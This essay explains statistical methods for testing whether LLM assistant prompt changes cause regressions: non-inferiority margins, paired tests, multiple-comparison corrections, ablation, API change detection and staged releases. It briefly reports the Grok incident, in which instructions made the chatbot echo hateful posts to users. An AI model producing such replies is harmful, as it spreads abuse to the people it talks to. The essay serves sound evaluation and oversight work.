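An assistant that answers every question about days with "30 days from purchase" would pass the first test and fail the other two. This is debug testing, with inputs chosen to expose faults, so the failure rate on look-alikes does not estimate how often customers will encounter a failure.

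### "No significant drop"

Even a test suite that covers the damaged behaviour can easily miss a small drop. Suppose the assistant handles billing questions other than refund deadlines well 70% of the time, and the patch reduces this to 67%. A team needs about 3,800 tests of each version to detect the drop at the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power. With 300 tests of each, it has only a 12% chance of detecting it. A relative drop of 3%, to 67.9%, would require about 7,600 tests of each version.

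Most teams that ran 300 tests of each version would therefore report "no significant drop", even though the patch had done harm. With an ordinary significance test, running fewer tests makes this result more likely. Anthropic doesn't say how large a drop its first evaluations could have detected, so it is unclear whether they covered the wrong tasks or too few tasks.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. It has three steps:

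1. Before testing, choose a margin, the largest drop that would be acceptable.
2. Subtract the old version's pass rate from the new one's, and calculate a 95% lower confidence bound for the difference.
3. Accept the new version only if a drop as large as the margin lies below that bound.

For example, if both versions pass 210 of 300 tests, the observed difference is zero but the lower bound on the difference is about −6 points, so the new version passes if the margin is 10 points but fails if it is 3. If the two versions are equally good, the team needs to run about 2,900 tests on each to have an 80% chance of passing with the 3-point margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes this test for cases where a new model is simpler or cheaper than the old one and only has to be about as accurate. A patch is similar because its benefit is in a different behaviour from the one being tested.

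The margin, like a pass mark, has to be set before the results are known. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) follows this rule. One of its experiments had no margin, so where the interval for a difference included zero, the paper reports only that it found no detectable effect. For a later experiment, the researchers set a margin of two percentage points in advance, so they could claim equivalence if the whole interval lay within that margin.

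A small test suite often can't show whether a patch has damaged other behaviour. *Stateful CARS* (2026) compares two versions of AI agents that have to obey a policy, using a non-inferiority margin of 0.10 on the reward they earn. All six sets of runs used the same 15 tasks. Four sets failed the non-inferiority test only because their intervals were wider than the margin, which is not evidence of harm. Two sets with the same configuration gave differences of −0.133 and +0.133.

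### Running both versions on the same conversations

A paired test gives both versions the same conversations, which avoids much of the noise that arises when one version happens to get harder ones. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of McNemar's 1947 test. Like PACE, it counts only the conversations that one version passes and the other fails. If the versions are equally good, each of these conversations is equally likely to favour either one.

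Suppose the old prompt passes 700 out of 1,000 conversations and the new one passes 670. A one-sided test that treats the two counts as independent gives a p-value of 7%. But if the results differ in only 100 conversations, the old prompt must have passed 65 of those and the new one the other 35. A fair coin gives 65 or more heads in 100 tosses only 0.2% of the time, so this is strong evidence of a drop.

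If f is the share of conversations on which the two results differ, and d is the drop, the number of conversations needed is about

7.85 · f / d²,

again for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. For a fall from 70% to 67%, this gives:

| Share of conversations with different results | Conversations to run on both versions |
|---|---|
| 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 870 |
| 20% | 1,700 |
| 43%, as if the results were unrelated | 3,800 |

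Kübler and colleagues tested models that had been compressed to make them cheaper to run. On 20,282 questions, they detected a 0.29 percentage point drop in accuracy in one compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, with a p-value of 2.5%. They also found that counting changed results is a poor substitute for measuring the drop in accuracy. Two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B each gave different results from the original on about 9% of questions, but only one had lost accuracy, by 0.79 percentage points.

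Pairing helps less when replies are random. In these experiments, rerunning the original Llama 3.1 8B changed the result on 1.3% of questions. But if an assistant passes a conversation half the time, two runs of the same prompt will give different results on it half the time. Before deciding how many conversations it needs, a team can estimate f by running the old prompt twice.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest leaving out questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness and dropped every question it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved one large test set and kept 86% to 89% of the results that compression later changed. Dropping these questions is riskier when testing a prompt edit, because compression disturbs a model a little everywhere, whereas a 25-word limit could ruin a conversation that the old prompt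 handled correctly every time.

### Fifty checks at once

Testing many behaviours makes it more likely that the team will find the damage, and also that it will find damage that isn't there. If a harmless patch goes through 50 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^50 = 92%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of checks, so each drop must be significant at the 0.1% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but detecting the fall from 70% to 67% with unpaired tests then takes about 8,200 tests of each version instead of 3,800.

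Pope et al. and Le Jeune et al. use the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method. For 50 checks, the team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 5% × its rank / 50. It reports the drop with that p-value and all drops ranked before it. If the checks are independent, false alarms make up at most 5% of the reported drops on average.

A team can also use the first round as a screen and repeat only the checks that raised an alarm, on fresh conversations. With 50 checks, it would expect about 2.5 false alarms in the first round, and the chance that any false alarm survives both rounds is about 12%. The screen still misses a real drop if the first round is too small to detect it.

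Averaging all the results avoids the false alarms but can hide the damage. If one of 50 equally large evaluations falls by three points and the rest don't change, the average falls by 0.06 points. Kübler and colleagues found that pooling all the results works best when damage is spread across many tasks. When only one task gets worse, it is better to take the largest drop and calculate how often chance alone would produce a drop that large among that many tasks. The second method suits a case like Anthropic's, where one evaluation in a broader set showed the problem.

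The number of checks depends on how finely the team divides its test suite. *CASPER* (2026) builds on an argument by Ma and colleagues that an LLM's failure on a single case doesn't establish a regression, while an overall average is too coarse. They recommend tracking groups of related cases on which the model should perform about equally well. A billing team might use one group for stolen cards and another for late fees.

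Requiring non-inferiority on every behaviour can reject nearly all harmless patches. If each of 50 independent tests has an 80% chance of passing a harmless patch, the patch will pass all of them about once in 70,000 attempts. Raising the chance of passing them all to 80%, with a 3-point margin, takes about 8,500 unpaired conversations with each version for every behaviour. At a cent each, the 850,000 conversations would cost $8,500, but few teams have 8,500 distinct scenarios for each of 50 behaviours. It is more practical to set margins for the few behaviours that matter most, such as protecting customers' details, and to screen the others for large drops.

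### Removing lines one at a time

Once a team knows that a prompt has done damage, it has to find the line responsible. It can do this by ablation, which means removing one part of the system and repeating the tests with everything else unchanged. Anthropic used ablation to identify its length limit as the cause, and xAI used it in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok posted hateful replies on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

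Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Grok's account about the investigation, in which ablations pointed to three instructions: not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post being answered, and to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. The instruction about tone made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread even when they were hateful. A reviewer might well have approved that instruction as a matter of style, and a test suite of polite posts would not have exposed the problem.

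*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an ablation measures what a component contributes when the other components are present. This can mislead when prompt lines overlap. Suppose two lines both ask for short answers, and either one is enough to make the answers worse. Removing only one changes nothing, so both look harmless. The team would have to remove both to find the damage, and a 40-line prompt has 780 possible pairs.

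Deleting a line also shortens the prompt, which might itself affect the replies. A team can check this by replacing the line with a neutral one of similar length. Ablating each of 40 lines and running 50 evaluations each time gives 2,000 comparisons, of which about 100 would be false positives at the 5% level if no line had any effect. Testing each patch separately before release is easier, because the team only has to compare the prompt with and without the new line.

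### Looking for changes nobody predicted

All these checks require somebody to have thought of the behaviour beforehand. The method of Pope and colleagues starts from the replies instead:

1. Group a varied collection of prompts by subject, and get replies to the same prompts from the old and new versions.
2. For each group, show a language model about 20 pairs of replies and have it describe how the two versions differ.
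3. Give another model that description and replies to other prompts in the group, without telling it which version wrote them. It scores how well each reply fits the description.
4. Check whether the scores separate the two versions better than chance would, and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all the groups.

In every run of the persona experiment, at least one description identified the added persona, and on average 65% of the groups led to a correct description. The researchers also tried the method on a model after knowledge editing, a narrower change that alters particular facts, and detected a difference in about 41 of 135 groups.

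*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, by Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, presents a related test. It samples many replies before and after a change and checks whether their meaning has shifted by more than the usual variation between replies, but it doesn't describe the difference. Neither method determines whether a change is for the worse, so a person still has to judge that.

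The refund team could apply Pope and colleagues' method to last month's conversations that weren't about refunds. The team would probably notice if the assistant had become curt, because curtness affects many replies. Rare damage is much harder to find this way. If the patch made the assistant reveal another customer's details in one reply in 200, the 20 pairs from a group would have only about a 10% chance of including an example.

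## Evidence after release, and how long a result lasts

A bound from 300 clean conversations applies to the service as it was when those conversations took place. Developers keep changing their services after release, and the companies that host the models sometimes change them without notice.

### What the tested configuration includes

The configuration is everything that helps determine what the customer reads. For the refund assistant, a full list would be:

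- the model, down to its exact version
- the whole system prompt, including rules that have nothing to do with refunds
- the tools it can use and the accounts it can open
- the documents it retrieves, such as the refund policy
- whatever it keeps from earlier messages or earlier conversations
- the sampling settings and the amount of reasoning it does before replying
- the filters and routing around it, which can block a reply or pass the customer to a different model

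A change voids the bound if it affects the text the model receives, how the model computes a reply, or what happens to the reply before it reaches the customer. A new colour scheme for the chat window leaves the bound intact, but correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt voids it. Although the correction will probably do no harm, the 300 tests can't establish that.

Besides the length limit, two changes outside the system prompt made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because its tests showed only slightly worse results for much shorter waits, but it reversed the change after users complained. The other change was meant to discard earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug made the tool discard it again on every later turn. The bug got through code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took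 more than a week to find it. Test conversations without a break of more than an hour would never have triggered it.

Zhao separates changes to the service from changes in how people use it and changes to the grader, because each affects a different part of the claim. For the refund patch, the consequences would be:

| What changes | What no longer holds | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt, tools, documents, memory or settings | The chance of failure in each kind of conversation | Run the test suite again |
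| Customers, season or market | The share of each kind of conversation | Reweight the old results and test whatever is new |
| The grader or its instructions | The share of failures it catches | Regrade the stored replies, and recheck the grader on known failures |
| The refund policy | The definition of a failure | Everything |

Rerunning 300 tests costs $3 at a cent per conversation, so a team can afford to do it after every change. If the team edits the prompt in response to a failure, it needs fresh conversations to test the new version.

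Old tests can sometimes count towards a claim about new conditions. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply conservative Bayesian inference to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving would add little. The car stays the same, so the example fits a new group of customers better than a new model. Reusing old tests also matters more where tests are expensive than it does for the refund team, which can run 120 conversations for $1.20.

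### Moving a prompt to a new model

Developers who rent a model can use it only until the provider shuts it down. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a business search product built on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting that model down, but only three months' notice for GPT-4.5-preview, which Tursio used next.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(why) is my prompt getting worse?*, were early to treat model updates as a testing problem. In a case study on detecting toxic text, they found that updates could make results worse and affect which prompt design to choose. They argued that developers would have to rethink regression testing for language models, because there is no simple definition of a correct answer, small changes in wording matter, and replies vary from run to run.

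Tursio's old prompts passed all of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed explicit instructions more closely but inferred less. For instance, it failed to sort results by date when asked about a trend "over time". Rewritten prompts passed every test on GPT-4.1. Developers had adjusted the prompts behind both perfect scores to those tests, so the scores overstate how well either version would do on new questions.

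Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept two prompts fixed and changed the model. The models graded how well passages answered search queries, on a scale from 0 to 3. One prompt asked for the grade directly, and the other had the model check each passage against a list of questions first. On one of the two collections they used, these shares of the grades matched those of human assessors:

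| Change of model | Direct prompt | Question-based prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen 3 8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 52.1% to 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 52.6% to 52.3% |

The same change of GPT model hurt one prompt and helped the other. Chance variation between runs can't explain differences this large, since repeating the tests on the Gemini Flash models changed the scores by only about 0.1 points.

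A newer model can be more accurate on average and still get some grades wrong that the older one got right. With the direct prompt, this happened with 5.7% of the grades that the older Flash Lite model had got right. For the change from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, where accuracy fell, the figure was 28%. The paper describes the 28% as a share of the old model's correct grades, but that would be too few to account for the fall in accuracy. The numbers are consistent if it is a share of all grades, which would make it nearly half of the correct ones.

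A team can't easily guess which cases an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answers, across five updates and six benchmarks, and found no single sign that worked for every kind of task. The refund team would have to rerun its tests after an update to find out whether the patch still worked.

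Many prompts do still work when the model is replaced. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly for call-centre staff. The team faces such a replacement about once a year. Two of the 11 candidate models couldn't reliably produce the required output format. Of the other nine, six gave more correct answers than the old model on both test sets, using the old prompt or, in one case, the old prompt with added examples. Adapting the prompt to one of the new models brought no clear improvement.

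Better answers overall don't guarantee that a model still follows a particular instruction. The same service is supposed to avoid phrases such as "according to my sources". When Casey and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode of one candidate, Qwen3-32B, the share of answers with unwanted phrases rose from 2.1% to 7.5% on their own test questions. The test set was small, so the rise was only a handful of answers and could be chance, but they dropped the setting because of it.

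Other transfer experiments also give mixed results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) took system prompts tuned for each of 11 models and tried them on the other ten. On average, these prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% relative to the receiving model's ordinary prompt. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), prompts shortened for one of six models usually worked on the others, but one shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B worked on none of them.

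The grader is often a language model too, and the study of search grades is directly relevant to it. If a team upgrades its grader between two test runs, it can't tell whether a different result comes from the assistant or the grader.

### Changes without notice

A developer may ask for a specific version of a model and still get a different one. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses through which programs call a model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 likely changes at 29 endpoints. At one hosting company, Fireworks, the rate was about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year.

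Their method sends the letter "x" and asks for a single token in reply. Many services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the method averages them over several requests and checks whether the averages have changed by more than the usual variation. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of further training. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices.

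Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the replies, and tests it on 131 endpoints. Neither method can determine whether a change is harmful, and either a new model or a new graphics chip can set off the alarm. An alarm would give the refund team a reason to rerun the 300 conversations.

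### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, a developer gives the new version to a small share of users and extends it to more if nothing goes wrong. This is further testing, but on real conversations, so the developer doesn't have to guess the operational profile and the model has no signs of an artificial test to react to.

Suppose a service has one million conversations a day and sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to the patched version. If the team sees no failures in a day, and would have seen any that occurred, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. The bound from 300 tests is more than 30 times as high.

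But few teams see every failure. If they notice only one in 50, the bound has to be 50 times as high:

| How the team looks for failures in the 10,000 conversations | Share of failures noticed | Bound after a day with none noticed |
|---|---|---|
| It sees every one | 100% | 0.03% |
| A model grades every conversation | 80% | 0.04% |
| People read 300 conversations chosen at random | 3% | 1.0% |
| It waits for complaints | 2% | 1.5% |

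Waiting for complaints from 10,000 customers therefore gives a weaker bound than carefully checking 300 conversations.

One in 50 is an assumption, but feedback can be that scarce. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant for hospital staff that invited a thumbs up or thumbs down after each answer. Staff rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or about one in 62. Trainee doctors used the assistant frequently but responded much less often than nurses, so a fault that mainly affected trainees would have been harder to notice. The one-in-62 figure includes positive ratings, and people may respond more readily to a bad answer, so it is not a detection rate.

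Wrong refund deadlines would probably produce even fewer immediate complaints. A customer who hears "60 days" has no reason to doubt it until the company refuses the refund on day 45, so a lack of complaints about one day's answers is weak evidence until several weeks later.

Complaints are more useful for comparing two versions. If the old prompt fails in 2% of conversations, a day's 10,000 conversations contain about 200 failures, of which customers report four. If the patch changed nothing, the chance of a day without a complaint would be only 2%. After such a day, the team could be fairly confident that the patch had helped, even though it could rule out only failure rates above 1.5%. This comparison assumes that customers are as likely to notice the patched assistant's errors as the old ones, but a patch may remove the blatant errors and leave those that customers tend to miss.

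Employees and volunteers may not use the service as customers do, and a sample from one day in the middle of a month may miss the disputes that follow a billing date. Failures can also cluster by user. If the 10,000 conversations come from 2,000 users with five each, and failures in the same user's conversations have a correlation of 0.1, the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.04% even if every failure is detected.

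Small companies learn much more slowly this way. At 100,000 billing conversations a month, 1% of traffic is about 33 conversations a day, so the refund team would need nine days to reach 299.

### Who pays for the failures

In a staged release, customers suffer the failures that the team is looking for. If the team notices one failure in 50 and stops the release at the first one it notices, an average of 50 customers will have been given a wrong deadline by then. This average is the same whatever the failure rate, but at a lower rate the 50 failures take longer to accumulate.

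If the model has given customers wrong refund deadlines, the company can repair most of the damage by searching the stored conversations for those deadlines and honouring them. After the faults in Claude Code, Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits, though this couldn't make up for the time they had lost.

A company can't undo the disclosure of one customer's address to another, or advice that leads someone to take a dangerous dose of medicine, so it would be unacceptable to discover a fault through fifty such cases. A small release stage may also miss the fault. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 90% chance of not occurring in the first 10,000, and at full release it would occur about ten times a day. A team needs good reasons to expect no harms like these before any customer uses the system.

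### Confidence from use without failures

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how far such a prior expectation, combined with a record of safe use, can justify a wider release. They have in mind self-driving vehicles, which companies usually introduce a few at a time.

Suppose the refund company worries that its assistant might reveal another customer's details. The software lets the assistant open only one account at a time, and engineers have checked this, so the team is 90% sure that a disclosure is impossible. The calculation goes like this:

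1. Let P be the prior probability that the failure can't happen, here 90%.
2. Give the remaining 10% to a single failure probability q. Suppose n conversations have passed without a failure. The chance that the next m do too is

 [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].

3. Use whichever q makes this chance lowest. No other way of spreading the 10% gives a worse result.

With P at 90%, the result is 95% if m is three times n. Each stage can therefore be three times as large as all the earlier ones together. At a million conversations a day, a release could proceed as follows:

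| Conversations so far without a failure | Next conversations covered at 95% | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 3% for a day |
| 40,000 | 120,000 | 12% for a day |
| 160,000 | 480,000 | 48% for a day |
| 640,000 | 1,920,000 | All of it for almost two days |

For the first 10,000 conversations, the team has no earlier record to rely on and can be only 90% sure that the failure won't occur. The total chance of a failure across all stages is still at most 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the failure can't happen at all.

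How many future conversations a clean record covers depends heavily on how sure the team already was that a failure was impossible. If the team was 50% sure instead of 90%, a clean record of 10,000 conversations covers only 2,000 more. If it was 95% sure, the record covers any number of further conversations, but only because the team started with that much confidence.

If a service gains users at a steady rate, the cover also runs out sooner than you would expect from the number of conversations. The total number of conversations grows with the square of the time, quadrupling when the time doubles. With P at 90%, a year without a failure covers only one more year.

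Bishop and colleagues explicitly assume that each conversation has the same chance of failure, independently of the others, and that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. The team must also notice every failure. If it would notice only one disclosure in 50, then 10,000 conversations count as about 200, and the next stage can have 600 conversations instead of 30,000.

If nobody can justify a belief that failure is impossible, the method can start from a belief that the failure rate is extremely low, but then it works only for a limited number of conversations. At a rate of one failure in ten million conversations, the 1.92 million conversations in the last row would still have about an 18% chance of containing a failure.

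A single failure also destroys the confidence, because it disproves the belief that the calculation started from. Bishop and colleagues add that repairs to a machine-learning system may not reliably improve it, and that its failure rate could go up and down. The method therefore suits harms that should never happen. The ordinary bounds are more useful for wrong refund deadlines, because the company expects a few of them.

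The record of use after release has to be detailed enough to support the claims based on it. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. They show that a log that counts failures without distinguishing these two kinds can lead to overconfident claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A support team should likewise record what went wrong in each failed conversation and which version of the service was running.

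### Writing the claim down

Zhao's customer-support example is a good model for a written claim. Besides its 2.5% limit on the upper bound, it specifies one version of the service, a described population of customers, and one billing dispute as the unit. Serious failures include giving materially wrong billing advice, disclosing private account information, and telling a customer that a problem is solved when it isn't. The decision expires after a stated period, or earlier if certain things change.

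A similar record for the refund patch might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Model version, full system prompt, settings, tools, documents, memory and filters, each with a date |
| Users | Customers with billing questions, in last month's proportions |
| Unit | One conversation, ending with an answer, a transfer to a person, the customer leaving, or 30 turns |
| Failure | Any refund deadline other than 30 days from purchase |
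| Grader | A named model and instructions, which caught 48 of 60 known failures |
| Evidence | 300 conversations the developer had not seen, run once, with no recorded failures |
| Result | Failure probability below 1.4%, with at least 90% confidence |
| Review date | Three months after the test |
| Earlier retest | Any change to the version, grader or refund policy, a new market, or a confirmed wrong deadline |

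Putting the grader's record next to the result shows why the bound is 1.4% rather than 1%. If the company requires 1%, the team needs either about 430 clean conversations with this grader or a better grader.

Zhao notes that continuous monitoring needs rules for repeated decisions. A team that retests after every change can divide its 5% risk among the retests, as it would among repeated attempts at a patch.

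### What developers publish about their tests

Published accounts of prompt testing contain some of these entries but rarely all of them. Anthropic has published the wording of its harmful length limit, the dates, the size of the drop and a list of new controls on prompt changes, but not the number of tests or an upper bound on any failure rate. Tripathi and colleagues publish their pass rates and procedure. They first run 110 questions, drawn from real workloads, on the new model and rewrite the prompts that fail. When all the questions pass, they run the older regression tests and add new questions to the first set if any of those tests fail.

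Casey and colleagues go furthest, because they also report how often their graders are wrong. They checked five automated measures against the judgement of three people and chose the best. Even the best measure accepted an estimated 38% of wrong answers on the company's own type of question, with a 90% interval from 19% to 58%. They included this uncertainty in their comparison of models. However, they studied correct answers in general and give no bound on how often any one unwanted behaviour occurs in use.
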